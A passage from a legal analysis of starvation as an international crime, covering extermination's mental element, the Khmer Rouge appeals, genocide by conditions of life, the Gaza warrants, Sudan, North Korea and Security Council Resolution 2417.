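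Even then, the footnote fits awkwardly. "Encouraging" an attack suggests that someone else is carrying it out, as when police stand by while party gangs strip farms of their grain. When withholding food is the entire attack, a prosecutor would do better to rely on the positive acts around it, such as an order to keep the warehouse shut or a refusal of foreign aid. There will often be such acts, because starving people try to move and a government determined to leave them hungry generally has to stop them.

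The footnote restricts only how a prosecutor proves the policy. The killing itself can be by omission, as the Rwanda tribunal held in a case described in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

Finally, the accused must know of the attack, but need not know its every feature or the details of the plan. A district official who cuts rations on orders from the capital, knowing that the neighbouring districts are starving under the same orders, meets this requirement.

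### What "calculated" demands

"Calculated" can mean either "likely" or "intended" in legal English. A trade name "calculated to deceive" is likely to deceive, whether or not its owner intended it to, whereas a calculated insult is deliberate. The Elements do not define the word.

Take a government that has conscripted 50,000 people to build a dam. The cabinet votes to halve their ration so that it can export more rice. Three ministers vote in favour:

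- The interior minister thinks the workers are enemies of the state and wants them dead.
- The trade minister wants only the foreign currency, but has read a medical report that leaves no real doubt that thousands will die on the new ration.
- The works minister has heard that some workers may die if the next harvest is late, and hopes that it won't be.

The interior minister acts with purpose, the trade minister with knowledge, and the works minister recklessly. At the ICC, the interior minister is guilty of extermination on any reading, if the other elements are present. The works minister is not guilty, because Article 30 excludes recklessness. The trade minister's guilt is disputed.

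The first argument for requiring purpose is that the definition already contains the word "intentional", so "calculated" would be redundant unless it required something more. "Calculated" also appears in the definition of genocide, where the perpetrator must want to destroy the group. Luciano cites several scholars who require a specific intent to destroy part of a population, and under the Elements, judges must construe crimes against humanity strictly.

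The argument for knowledge is partly grammatical. The statute applies "calculated" to the conditions of life, so the word may describe what a ration will do to people rather than what the minister wants. The Elements for genocide list the intent to destroy a group and the calculated conditions as separate requirements, which suggests that "calculated" does not by itself mean "intended to destroy". For extermination, they list the calculated conditions but no separate intent to destroy. This isn't conclusive, since the intent in genocide concerns a protected group "as such" and would need its own entry anyway. Still, Article 30 is the default rule, and "calculated" does not clearly displace it. The knowledge reading seems better for the ICC, though no ICC trial judgment has settled the point.

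The choice of test may matter less in practice than in theory. The Elements allow judges to infer intent from the circumstances, and a minister who keeps rations low after a thousand people have died will have trouble persuading them that he did not want the deaths. Luciano accepts the stricter test but finds that Soviet leaders met it in two famines, relying heavily on evidence that they continued their policies after learning that people were starving. This evidence directly shows that the leaders knew about the starvation, but their purpose still has to be inferred from it.

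Earlier tribunals sometimes required much less. In 1999, trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal said that recklessness or even gross negligence about whether people would die was enough for extermination, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reports that trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal confirmed this in 2002. Appeal judges at the Rwanda tribunal were later stricter, and referred to conditions that "would inevitably lead to death" and to an accused who intended that result. Neither tribunal's statute had a provision like Article 30, so their judges had more freedom than the ICC's.

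### Rice, rations and labour in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and forced at least two million people from the city into the countryside. Between September 1975 and early 1977, they moved at least another 300,000 to 400,000 people around the country, many of them by truck, boat or packed train. The regime abolished money and markets and organized the population into cooperatives and work brigades, so almost everyone depended on the authorities for food.

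The party set a national target of three tonnes of rice per hectare, more than double what Cambodian fields had usually produced before the war. Cooperatives had to deliver rice to the state, and local officials who feared punishment for missing the target could meet their deliveries by sending away rice that people needed to eat. The government kept exporting rice. People dug canals and built dams by hand, often while eating little more than thin rice gruel, and the sick had few medicines.

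Experts estimate that about two million people died under the regime from starvation, sickness and murder (Amnesty International, *Cambodia*, 2022). Fry and van Sliedregt explain in *Targeted Groups, Rape and Dolus Eventualis* (2020) that the trial judges had a range of 1.5 to 2 million before them and became more cautious about relying on it because reliable statistics did not exist.

A UN-backed court, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), tried Khieu Samphan, the former head of state, and Nuon Chea, the party's second in command, dividing the charges between two trials. The first, Case 002/01, covered forced movements of people and a massacre at Tuol Po Chrey. The second, Case 002/02, included the cooperatives and worksites. The court had to apply international law as it stood in 1975, so its rulings may guide the ICC's judges but do not bind them.

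### The 2016 appeal

In 2014, the trial judges convicted both men of extermination for the evacuation of Phnom Penh, the later transfers and the massacre. For the deaths from hunger and exhaustion, they relied on *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept close to recklessness. A person has this state of mind if he knows that his conduct will probably kill and accepts that possibility.

In the ECCC's *Appeal Judgement* (2016), the judges rejected this standard for extermination and required "direct intent to kill on a large scale". The perpetrator must have "desired" the killing, whether or not he was certain that it would happen, and "mere knowledge that deaths may occur would be insufficient".

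The judges reached this view by looking at the trials after the Second World War, where "extermination" covered much of what lawyers now call genocide. They concluded that extermination means aiming to eliminate people as members of a group or population, and they thought that merely accepting a risk was incompatible with that aim. They rejected Nuon Chea's further argument that the accused must know of a "vast murderous enterprise", and said it was enough that the perpetrator was aware of killing on a large scale.

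The same judges held that *dolus eventualis* is enough for murder as a crime against humanity. The prosecutors had warned that different standards would produce an anomaly, because a person could be guilty of murder on a massive scale without being guilty of extermination. The judges replied that the two crimes are separate and have their own definitions. This answer is coherent, but it does not remove the anomaly. Deaths from hunger are affected more than deaths by shooting, because officials who starve people are often after their labour or grain, while a firing squad plainly intends to kill.

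Under this ruling, the interior minister in the dam example is guilty of extermination and the works minister may be guilty of murder. It is less clear whether the trade minister is guilty of extermination. The word "desired" suggests that he is not, since he would have been glad if the workers had lived. But lawyers in civil law systems sometimes use "direct intent" to include consequences that a person is practically certain of, and the judges held only that knowing deaths *may* occur is not enough. They did not need to decide whether practical certainty is enough, because the trial judges had found only that the perpetrators accepted a risk.

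The extermination convictions for the two population movements also failed on the question of scale. The trial judges had found that "at least several thousand people died" in the evacuation of Phnom Penh, and the appeal judges examined the estimates behind that figure. Ieng Sary, the regime's foreign minister, had told a German magazine that 2,000 to 3,000 people died. The journalist Philip Short gave a middle figure of 20,000 but called the toll "unprovable". The historian Ben Kiernan had interviewed 36 evacuees from groups totalling 376 people, of whom two had died, a baby and an elderly woman. That death rate of 0.53% implies about 10,600 deaths in a population of two million.

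The judges rightly found the sample too small to prove the figure beyond reasonable doubt. The 376 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, two deaths among them would be consistent with a total from a little over 1,000 to nearly 40,000. But the low end of that range is many times the number of deaths that other judges have accepted as a mass killing, and all three estimates, though weak, were also in the thousands. The appeal judges in effect wanted proof of individual deaths, and for the evacuation they had reliable proof of only a few.

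The appeal judges treated the later transfers in the same way. Witnesses had described bodies beside the railway and people dying of exhaustion in crowded wagons, and one refugee said that a tenth of the people on her journey had died. The trial judges called the deaths before them a "representative sample" of a massive total. The appeal judges set aside the written statements and general hearsay because the trial judges had not explained why they trusted them. The remaining evidence showed a small number of deaths in different provinces over two years, and the trial judges had never said whether they thought the total was in the dozens, hundreds or thousands. The party leadership had "ignored the lessons" of the first evacuation, but the appeal judges took this as evidence that it accepted a risk, not that it intended to kill on a massive scale.

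At Tuol Po Chrey, by contrast, the number of deaths could be estimated from the evidence. Khmer Rouge soldiers took former officials and soldiers of the defeated government there in trucks and killed them. A witness spoke of ten to fifteen trucks, and the trial judges accepted an average of 25 to 30 people in each. The lower figures give 250 deaths, and the appeal judges upheld the finding of extermination. For the marches and train journeys, they reclassified the deaths from the later transfers as murder and confirmed that murder had occurred during the evacuation.

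Nuon Chea also argued that in a city the size of Phnom Penh, about 4,000 people would have died over those weeks anyway. Defendants in any famine case are likely to use this argument. The judges replied that "a wrongdoer must take the victim as he finds him" (ECCC, *Summary of the Supreme Court Chamber Appeal Judgement*, 2016). If the march shortened a sick woman's life, it does not matter that her illness would soon have killed her.

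This rule is important for starvation, which kills the weakest first, but it addresses only part of the argument. It covers people whose deaths the march hastened, but not those who would have died on the same day without it. Estimating how many deaths a policy caused still requires comparing the death toll with normal mortality. Dannenbaum points out that the long delay between the order and the harm makes this harder.

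### Deaths at the worksites

Case 002/02 included alleged crimes at cooperatives and worksites. The trial judges convicted Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan in 2018, and Nuon Chea died the following year. The appeal judges ruled on Khieu Samphan's appeal in September 2022 and issued the full text that December. According to the ECCC's *The Court Report 2018-2022* (2022), they upheld convictions for crimes including genocide, extermination, murder and the enslavement of people at cooperatives and worksites across the country.

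The appeal judges' main ruling on deaths from living conditions concerned how far responsibility extends up the chain of command. The trial judges had classed these deaths as murders but had treated Khieu Samphan as having aided them. They thought he could be liable through a "joint criminal enterprise" only if he directly intended the deaths. This doctrine makes people who share a criminal plan responsible for the crimes that carry it out.

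The appeal judges disagreed. They held that the doctrine also applies when all the participants willingly agree to a plan that will probably involve the crime, according to the ECCC's *The Court Report 2023* (2023). Senior leaders who agreed to set up the cooperatives and worksites could therefore be full participants in murder when people foreseeably died from lack of food, shelter and medical care, even if those leaders never visited the sites or wanted anyone to die.

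ABILA cites the 2022 judgment to show that starvation can be extermination. For deaths from conditions at the worksites, however, the judgment is better authority for murder, because the judges widened the leaders' responsibility only for that crime. They kept the 2016 position that a leader who merely accepted that workers would probably die was not guilty of extermination.

The ICC could not easily copy this solution. Its Elements of Crimes set no special mental requirement for murder, so Article 30 applies and recklessness is not enough. The works minister could therefore be convicted of murder at the tribunal in Phnom Penh but should be acquitted at the ICC. The trade minister, who was practically certain of the deaths, could still be convicted of murder at the ICC even if judges decide that extermination requires purpose. In the Gaza warrants of 2024, ICC judges likewise found grounds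 for murder but not for extermination.

### The people who survive

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 dam workers die. A conviction for extermination or murder would concern those 500. The other 49,500 might have gone hungry for a year, and some of their children might never reach a normal height. Their hunger could help prove the conditions at the site, but neither crime covers their suffering. ABILA gives this as one reason for making starvation a separate crime against humanity.

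Under existing law, prosecutors can charge the survivors' suffering as "other inhumane acts". The ECCC convicted Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, on this basis in its first case. Luciano recounts that Duch, who ran a Khmer Rouge prison, had deliberately kept the inmates short of food to control the prison and prevent riots. The charge requires proof of great suffering or serious injury, but not of death. The accused's knowledge can also be easier to prove, because an official who halves a ration can hardly doubt that people will suffer, even if he is unsure whether anyone will die.

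## What has been charged and found in Gaza, Sudan and other cases

Deliberately starving people can also amount to genocide, persecution or "other inhumane acts", none of which requires a war. Prosecutors, judges and UN investigators have applied these categories, along with extermination and the war crime of starvation, in cases from Bosnia to North Korea. Most of these efforts have led to warrants and reports, and few to convictions. The best-known case, the ICC's over Gaza, has not come to trial.

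### Genocide by conditions of life

One form of genocide is imposing living conditions that are meant to destroy a group. Article 6(c) of the Rome Statute copies it from the Genocide Convention of 1948. Under the Elements of Crimes, the prosecutor must prove that:

- the accused inflicted certain conditions of life on at least one person, for example by withholding food or medical services;
- the victim belonged to a national, ethnic, racial or religious group;
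- the accused intended to destroy that group, in whole or in part, "as such";
- the conditions were calculated to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part;
- the conduct was part of a manifest pattern of similar conduct against the group, or could have destroyed the group by itself.

In 1998, judges at the Rwanda tribunal gave a bare subsistence diet as an example of a method that does not kill people at once but is ultimately meant to destroy them.

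Intent to destroy the group is usually the hardest element of genocide to prove, and on the prevailing view, knowledge alone does not establish it. A government that starves a rebel province may know that most people there belong to one ethnic group, yet aim only to defeat the rebels. The intended destruction must also be physical. Using hunger to drive a group off its land is a crime, but it is not by itself genocide if the perpetrators intend the group to survive elsewhere.

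The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has never found that a state committed this form of genocide. It had a good opportunity to do so in The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Before the judgment, a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that Myanmar's army had turned a strategy for cutting rebels off from food and money into a system for depriving Rohingya civilians.

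On 19 November 2026 the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide (EJIL: Talk!, *Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026). It was the first time the court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide, according to *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026). But the finding rested on killings, serious harm and measures to prevent births. The judges did not have enough evidence that Myanmar's restrictions on basic goods and services would create destructive conditions of life (DeHahn, *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, 2026).

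The judges inferred Myanmar's intent partly from discriminatory laws and the burning of Rohingya villages while neighbouring ones were left untouched. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) object that this approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The approach may help states prove intent in future starvation cases, but they would still have to prove that the hunger was severe enough to destroy the group. This part of The Gambia's case failed on that point.

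### Persecution and other inhumane acts

Persecution is the severe deprivation of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of a group's political, national, ethnic, religious or other identity. The accused need not intend to destroy the group, but at the ICC the prosecutor must connect the persecution to another crime against humanity or another crime the court can try.

"Other inhumane acts" cause great suffering or serious injury and are similar in nature and gravity to the listed crimes against humanity. The accused must have known the facts that make the acts similar, but need not have singled out a group.

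Suppose a governor closes the flour depots in a religious minority's villages but keeps them open in neighboring villages. People become thin and ill, but nobody dies. If the closures are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, causing this suffering can be an inhumane act, and targeting the minority's villages can make it persecution. It is genocide only if the governor intends to destroy the minority, not if he is trying to make its members vote for him.

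### How much proof each decision needs

ICC judges issue a warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person committed a crime. They need "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. UN inquiries generally use the reasonable grounds standard and cannot convict anyone. The ICJ requires fully conclusive evidence before it holds a state responsible for genocide.

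The genocide charge against Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president, depended on the standard of proof. In 2009, ICC judges issued a warrant for war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur, in western Sudan, but left out genocide because the evidence was open to other reasonable explanations. The appeal judges held that prosecutors must exclude such explanations to win a conviction, but not to get a warrant. In 2010 the first judges issued a second warrant, which included genocide by inflicting destructive conditions of life. They relied partly on evidence that government forces had contaminated wells and water pumps in towns where the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa lived. Sudan has not handed Bashir over, so no trial court has tested the charge.

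### Two convictions from the Yugoslav wars

In March 1995, the Bosnian Serb leadership ordered its army to create "an unbearable situation of total insecurity with no hope of further survival" in the besieged enclaves of Srebrenica and Žepa. The order, Directive 7, also called for discreetly restricting permits for supplies. By early July, Srebrenica's mayor was reporting deaths from starvation.

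Radivoje Miletić, a senior staff officer, had drafted the directive and helped to control the aid convoys. In 2010, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him of crimes including persecution and the inhumane act of forcible transfer, and sentenced him to 19 years, which the appeal judges reduced to 18. The tribunal's statute had no separate crime of starvation. Persecution and forcible transfer also fit the evidence, because the army restricted food to make the enclaves' Muslim population leave. His conviction shows that an officer can be held criminally responsible for how he handles convoy permits, though the case also involved a military assault and the removal of the population.

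A Croatian court applied the ban on starvation more directly. In the autumn of 1991, the Yugoslav army shelled the port of Zadar, and residents went for weeks without running water or electricity. In April 1997 the district court there convicted Momčilo Perišić, who had commanded the town's artillery school, and eighteen others. The ICRC's study of customary law cites the judgment as an example of a national court applying the ban.

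The Zadar judgment is a weak precedent because the accused were tried in absentia and starvation was one part of a case mainly about shelling. Perišić, by then chief of the Yugoslav general staff, was out of Croatia's reach. Still, a national court treated starvation as a crime a year before the Rome Statute did.

### The warrants over Gaza

On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli defence minister, Yoav Gallant, announced a "complete siege" of Gaza, with no electricity, food or fuel. On 21 November 2024, three ICC judges issued warrants for Gallant, who had left office by then, and for the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. They were the court's first warrants for the war crime of starvation. The warrants remain secret, but the judges described their findings in a public ICC statement, *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants* (2024).

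The judges first had to classify the conflict, because the court's original starvation crime covers only international conflicts. They treated the fighting between Israel and Hamas as a non-international conflict. But they applied the law of international conflict to Israel's alleged starvation of Gaza's civilians, partly because Israel occupies at least part of Palestine. They therefore did not need the 2019 amendment, which extended the crime to non-international conflicts.

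The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men "intentionally and knowingly" deprived Gaza's civilians of food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity between 8 October 2023 and 20 May 2024. They based this finding on the men's role in impeding aid and their failure to facilitate it. Cutting electricity and fuel had also reduced the water supply and hospitals' ability to treat people.

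Israel let some aid in during those months and at times increased it. The judges thought these decisions were often conditional, and that Israel made them in response to foreign pressure or American requests rather than to ensure adequate supplies. They could identify no clear military need for restricting relief. They also considered how long the deprivation lasted and a statement by Netanyahu linking the halt in supplies to the goals of the war.

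If that statement shows that Netanyahu was using hunger to achieve a war aim, the prosecution could meet even the stricter reading of the war crime at trial, which requires purpose. The judges did not say publicly which reading they adopted.

They found grounds for three crimes against humanity as well:

- **Murder**, for civilians, including children, who died of malnutrition and dehydration.
- **Other inhumane acts**, for limiting medical supplies, especially anaesthetics. Doctors had to operate on wounded people and amputate limbs, including children's, without them.
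- **Persecution**, for depriving a significant part of the population of rights such as life and health on political or national grounds.

The judges also thought that in two incidents the men had failed, as superiors, to prevent or punish the war crime of directing attacks at civilians.

### Why the judges left out extermination

The prosecutor had alleged extermination "and/or murder" over the deaths from starvation. The judges accepted that the shortages created conditions "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of the civilian population", and that people had died as a result. But they could not find that all the elements of extermination were met on the prosecution's material, which covered the period up to 20 May 2024.

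The judges did not say publicly which element of extermination was missing. It was most likely the mass killing. Murder requires only one death, and in June 2024 the World Health Organization put the recorded deaths from malnutrition in Gaza at 32. Recorded deaths are a minimum, but prosecutors need deaths they can attribute. The same judges found grounds for extermination against the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif over the massacres of 7 October, when gunmen killed large numbers of people at several places on one day.

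The omission is not an acquittal, and prosecutors can ask the judges to add crimes to a warrant. By autumn 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 400 deaths from malnutrition. To bring charges over those deaths, prosecutors would have to prove who was responsible for conditions after May 2024. Gallant left office in November 2024, so the case against him would be weaker for events in 2025.

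### Israel's denial and its challenges

Israel denies starving anyone. *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (Opinio Juris, 2026) recounts that Netanyahu called the idea of a deliberate starvation policy "ridiculous" after the prosecutor applied for the warrants. Israeli officials say they let in large quantities of food, and blame Hamas for stealing it and the UN for failing to distribute it. A trial court would have to examine how much food entered, who could reach it, and what the two men knew about the shortfall. The judges who issued the warrants had heard the prosecution's evidence, but no defence evidence tested by cross-examination.

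Israel's main legal challenge is to the ICC's jurisdiction. Israel has never joined the court, whose jurisdiction here rests on Palestine's membership. In a September 2024 filing, Israel relied on the Oslo Accords, its 1990s agreements with the Palestinians (State of Israel, 2024). *The court that forgot the law*, an opinion piece (Ioannidis, 2026), explains the argument that the accords never gave the Palestinian Authority criminal jurisdiction over Israelis, so it had none to pass on to the court. ICC prosecutors reply that a state joining the court accepts the court's jurisdiction and does not delegate its own.

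Other critics question whether Palestine was a state when it joined the ICC in 2015. A paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2026) also argues that the Palestinian applicant exercised no governmental authority in Gaza then. In 2021, ICC judges held by a majority that the court's territorial jurisdiction included Gaza, without deciding whether Palestine was a state for other purposes.

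The rulings since then have mostly been about timing:

- In November 2024, the judges rejected Israel's challenge as premature, because they had not yet issued a warrant.
- On 24 April 2025, the appeal judges reversed that ruling and told the lower judges to consider the substance of the challenge. They declined to suspend the warrants, so Opinio Juris' *The Appeals Chamber Decides Israel’s Appeals* (2025) called the result a partial win that meant very little in practice.
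- In July 2025, the lower judges refused to withdraw the warrants. In October they refused permission to appeal, reasoning that the appeal judges had known about the warrants and left them alone, according to the extracts in *Israel & the International Criminal Court*.
- In December 2025, the appeal judges ruled that the prosecutor did not have to give Israel a new notice of the investigation after 7 October 2023.

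The last ruling, decided 3–2, was on a dispute about notice, although JURIST's *ICC appeals chamber affirms jurisdiction to investigate alleged war crimes in Gaza* presents it as a ruling on jurisdiction. The judges have had Israel's jurisdictional challenge back since April 2025, and according to Ioannidis it was still undecided in November 2026. The challenge is serious, and if it succeeds, the warrants will lose their basis, whatever the evidence of starvation.

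### The case in late 2026

Neither man has appeared before the court. Its member states have a duty to arrest them, but the court has no police of its own. In July 2026 Netanyahu's plane crossed the airspace of several member states on the way to Washington, according to Justice in Conflict's *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026).

The ICC cannot hold a trial without the accused present, but it can hold a pretrial hearing on whether to confirm the charges, as it did in 2025 for the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony. The Opinio Juris post of August 2026 urged prosecutors to seek such a hearing for Netanyahu and Gallant, partly to answer the claim that the prosecutors lack evidence, but found no sign that they intended to. The hearing would also apply a higher standard of proof than the arrest warrants did, since judges would need substantial grounds to confirm the charges.

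The court's member states removed Karim Khan, the prosecutor who had sought the warrants, in 2026 over allegations of misconduct, which he denies. On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions from individual officials to the court itself. Keshkentii and Plesser dispute the court's jurisdiction over Gaza but regard American sanctions on its judges and prosecutors as incompatible with judicial independence.

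### The UN commission's genocide finding

In September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry chaired by Navi Pillay, a former president of the Rwanda tribunal, concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention. One was deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy a group, a finding the commission based on the siege, the obstruction of aid and the destruction of medical services. The commission also found that Netanyahu, Gallant and President Isaac Herzog had incited genocide.

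Israel's foreign ministry called the report "distorted and false", said it relied on Hamas's claims, and demanded that the commission be abolished. Israel says it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people, and cites its evacuation warnings and the aid it let in as evidence that it did not intend to destroy them.

The disagreement is mostly about intent. Pillay's commission applied the ICJ's test, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from a pattern of conduct, and concluded that it was. The commission cited statements by Israeli leaders and the continued deprivation after warnings and court orders. The obvious competing inference is that Israel restricted supplies to pressure Hamas and recover the hostages.

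That explanation would help against a charge of genocide, although a person can intend to destroy a group and also have a military aim. It would help much less against the war crime of starvation, which involves using civilians' hunger to gain an advantage over an enemy. A lawyer defending an official against both charges would be safer arguing that there was no policy of deprivation.

The commission investigated without Israel's cooperation, and its findings do not bind the ICJ or the ICC. Neither court has found that Israel committed genocide, and the ICC warrants do not include that charge.

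### The International Court of Justice on aid

South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023. The court's orders so far are provisional measures, which protect rights while the case is pending and do not decide its outcome. In January 2024, the judges ordered Israel to take "immediate and effective measures" to enable aid and basic services to reach Gaza. In March, they wrote that "famine is setting in" and ordered Israel to cooperate with the UN in providing aid "at scale", including through more land crossings. In May, they ordered Israel to keep the Rafah crossing open for aid.

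These orders bind Israel, which says it complies with its obligations. South Africa submitted a dossier alleging that it does not in August 2026, according to the Palestinian agency WAFA's *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026). A judgment is still years away. South Africa's next submission is due in November 2027 and Israel's reply in May 2029, as allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026) reports.

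In October 2025, the court gave its fullest account of the law on aid in a separate advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The judges said Israel, as an occupying power, must ensure that Palestinians have the essentials of daily life. As long as supplies are inadequate, it must also agree to and facilitate relief schemes, including those run by UN agencies. They added that Israel must respect the prohibition on starving civilians as a method of warfare. Israel rejected the opinion, which is not binding.

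The court was asked what Israel's obligations were, so its opinion is not a verdict that Israel used starvation as a weapon. The opinion could still help a prosecutor. Because the duty to facilitate relief requires action, an official who knows of it will find it harder to present a closed crossing as a mere failure to help. The prosecutor would have to prove that official's intent separately.

### Sudan and the siege of El Fasher

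Sudan's army has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias used in Darfur in the 2000s. In June 2024, UN experts accused both sides of using food as a weapon. The most detailed findings concern the RSF's siege of El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, which began in the spring of 2024 and ended when the city fell in October 2025.

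By August 2025, researchers at Yale had used satellite images to map 31 kilometres of earth walls that the RSF had raised around the city. The walls made it harder to bring food in and to escape. People inside ate ambaz, an animal feed made from the residue of peanuts pressed for oil.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2025 that the RSF and its allies had used starvation as a method of warfare. It said that depriving civilians of food, medicine and relief supplies might amount to extermination, and found that the RSF had committed other crimes against humanity, including persecution. After the city fell, RSF fighters killed large numbers of residents. In February 2026 the mission concluded that the campaign against non-Arab communities, especially the Zaghawa and the Fur, bore the "hallmarks of genocide". The genocidal acts it identified included inflicting destructive conditions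 of life.

The case for genocide in El Fasher combines the siege with the mission's evidence that RSF fighters selected people by ethnicity when they killed and raped. Hunger by itself could have been a way to force the army's garrison to surrender, but the evidence of ethnic selection makes it easier to interpret the siege as part of an effort to destroy a group. The RSF denies targeting civilians. Like the Gaza commission's conclusions, these are investigators' findings, and a prosecutor would still have to connect them to particular commanders.

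Sudan is not a member of the ICC, so the court has jurisdiction there only over Darfur, which the Security Council referred to it in 2005. That referral covers El Fasher but not Khartoum, Gezira or the Kordofan states, where the court cannot prosecute starvation without a new referral or Sudan's consent.

The second limit is that the war crime of starvation may not apply. The conflict is generally classed as a civil war, so the 1998 starvation crime does not cover it. It is unclear whether the 2019 amendment does, and no court has decided. The amendment's restriction on the court's powers protects members that have not ratified it. Sudan is not a member, so a prosecutor could argue that the Security Council's referral brings in the amended statute. The defence would answer that the Council referred Darfur fourteen years before the amendment existed, and that Sudan has never accepted it.

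Charges of extermination, persecution and genocide avoid this problem, so they are safer for El Fasher. Prosecutions may still take a long time. The court's first conviction over Darfur came in October 2025, twenty years after the referral, when it found the militia leader Ali Kushayb guilty over attacks in 2003 and 2004.

### North Korea

In the 1990s, a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people in North Korea, which was not under siege. Floods and the end of Soviet support had damaged an economy in which most people depended on state rations. In 2014, a UN commission of inquiry chaired by the Australian judge Michael Kirby found that officials had committed crimes against humanity, including what it called "the inhumane act of knowingly causing prolonged starvation".

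Kirby's commission found that officials had made decisions to preserve the political system while fully aware that these would worsen the hunger and contribute to deaths. It did not claim that the government had caused the floods or wanted the population to starve. The authorities kept aid workers out of some of the hungriest areas and punished people for travelling or trading to find food. The commission also criticised their spending priorities, and reported that luxury imports had reached about $646 million in 2012. It found extermination in the political prison camps, where guards kept inmates on starvation rations.

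The famine could not be charged as the war crime of starvation because it had no connection with fighting. A charge of extermination for the general population could have failed if judges required a purpose to kill. For inhumane acts, the intent requirement would be met if officials knew great suffering would follow. Prosecutors would also have to prove an attack on civilians, and bad harvests and a failing ration system do not amount to one. The case therefore depends on what officials did to stop people from getting food in other ways.

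North Korea rejected the report as a fabrication. It did not let the commission into the country, and the commission relied heavily on public hearings and confidential interviews with people who had left. Their testimony is good evidence of what happened to them, but less direct evidence of what leaders in Pyongyang knew and decided. In December 2014 the UN General Assembly encouraged the Security Council to consider referring North Korea to the ICC. The Council has never made the referral, and no court has tried anyone for the famine.

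## Security Council Resolution 2417 and how it works

On 24 May 2018 the fifteen members of the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2417, which condemns the starvation of civilians in war and asks the UN Secretary-General to warn the Council when a conflict threatens to cause famine. The Council can demand access for aid and punish obstruction with sanctions, so it can act sooner than a criminal court, which holds trials only after people have starved.

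*Preventing Starvation Crimes* (Goetz, 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, traces the resolution to 2017, when conflict had put more than 20 million people in north-east Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen at risk of starvation. The Netherlands drafted the text with Côte d'Ivoire, Kuwait and Sweden. According to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2417 (2018), Security Council Strongly Condemns Starving of Civilians* (2018), the Dutch representative said that the Council had never before unequivocally condemned starvation as a method of warfare.

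### What the text says

The preamble notes that starving civilians as a method of warfare can be a war crime. Paragraph 1 restates that, under the law of war, the fighting parties must not attack objects indispensable to survival. They also have a weaker duty to take "constant care" to spare markets, mills, warehouses and transport hubs.

Paragraph 5 condemns starvation as a method of warfare "in a number of conflict situations", without naming any. Paragraph 6 condemns the "unlawful" denial of humanitarian access, which leaves room for controls that the law allows, such as searching a convoy for weapons. Under paragraph 4, unlawful denial may amount to a threat to international peace and security. ELAC's *Conflict Induced Hunger* (2023), a policy paper from Oxford, points out that such a threat allows the Council to use its strongest powers.

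The remaining paragraphs that matter most concern consequences and reporting:

- Paragraph 9 recalls that the Council "has adopted and can consider to adopt" sanctions against people or organizations that obstruct aid.
- Paragraph 10 strongly urges states to investigate starvation within their own jurisdiction and, "where appropriate", to take action against those responsible.
- Paragraph 12 asks the Secretary-General to "report swiftly" when there is a risk of conflict-induced famine and widespread food insecurity. The Council expresses its intention to give such reports its "full attention".
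- Paragraph 13 asks for a yearly briefing on how the resolution is working.

ELAC notes that better reporting is the only specific follow-up the resolution requires. The resolution creates no crime or court, so a prosecutor would have to charge the war crime of starvation or another existing offence. It imposes no sanctions and does not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Council imposes them. It also sets no level of hunger at which the Secretary-General must report, and no deadline for the Council to respond.

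The resolution applies only to armed conflict. North Korea's famine in the 1990s would not have triggered a report under paragraph 12, and neither would a government's decision to starve a province in peacetime. Russia voted for the text, but its representative said that food prices, climate change and sanctions also cause hunger, and that solving those problems went beyond the Council's role.

### From hunger data to a Council decision

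The process starts with hunger data, mostly from the IPC and from FEWS NET, an American-funded early warning network. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, uses the data to write a confidential warning to Council members, called a "white note". A member can then ask for a meeting. Since 2019, elected members have taken turns as informal "focal points" on hunger, and the focal points often make the request.

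Council members can disagree about the kind of meeting as well as its subject. They may meet in public, hold closed consultations, raise the matter under "any other business", or hold an informal dialogue that leaves no record. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members, while a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

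The system came closest to working as intended in South Sudan. Goetz reports that after a white note briefing in 2018, the Council adopted Resolution 2428, which recognised the threat of famine there and imposed an arms embargo. The Council also sanctioned Paul Malong, a former army chief, partly because he had allegedly ordered troops in early 2016 to stop supplies from crossing the Nile, blocking food for at least two weeks. But the Council had set up its South Sudan sanctions in 2015, and Resolution 2428 does not cite Resolution 2417, so it is unclear how much difference the new procedure made.

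### Where the warning over Tigray stalled

In October 2020, the IPC classified 12% of the population of Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, as in crisis or emergency. It projected that this would rise to 22% in early 2021, assuming conflict did not make hunger notably worse. War broke out on 4 November. The Ethiopian government cut off the internet, telephones and banks, and aid workers lost access to much of the region. By the second week people were warning of famine, but the analysts could no longer collect the data they needed to confirm it.

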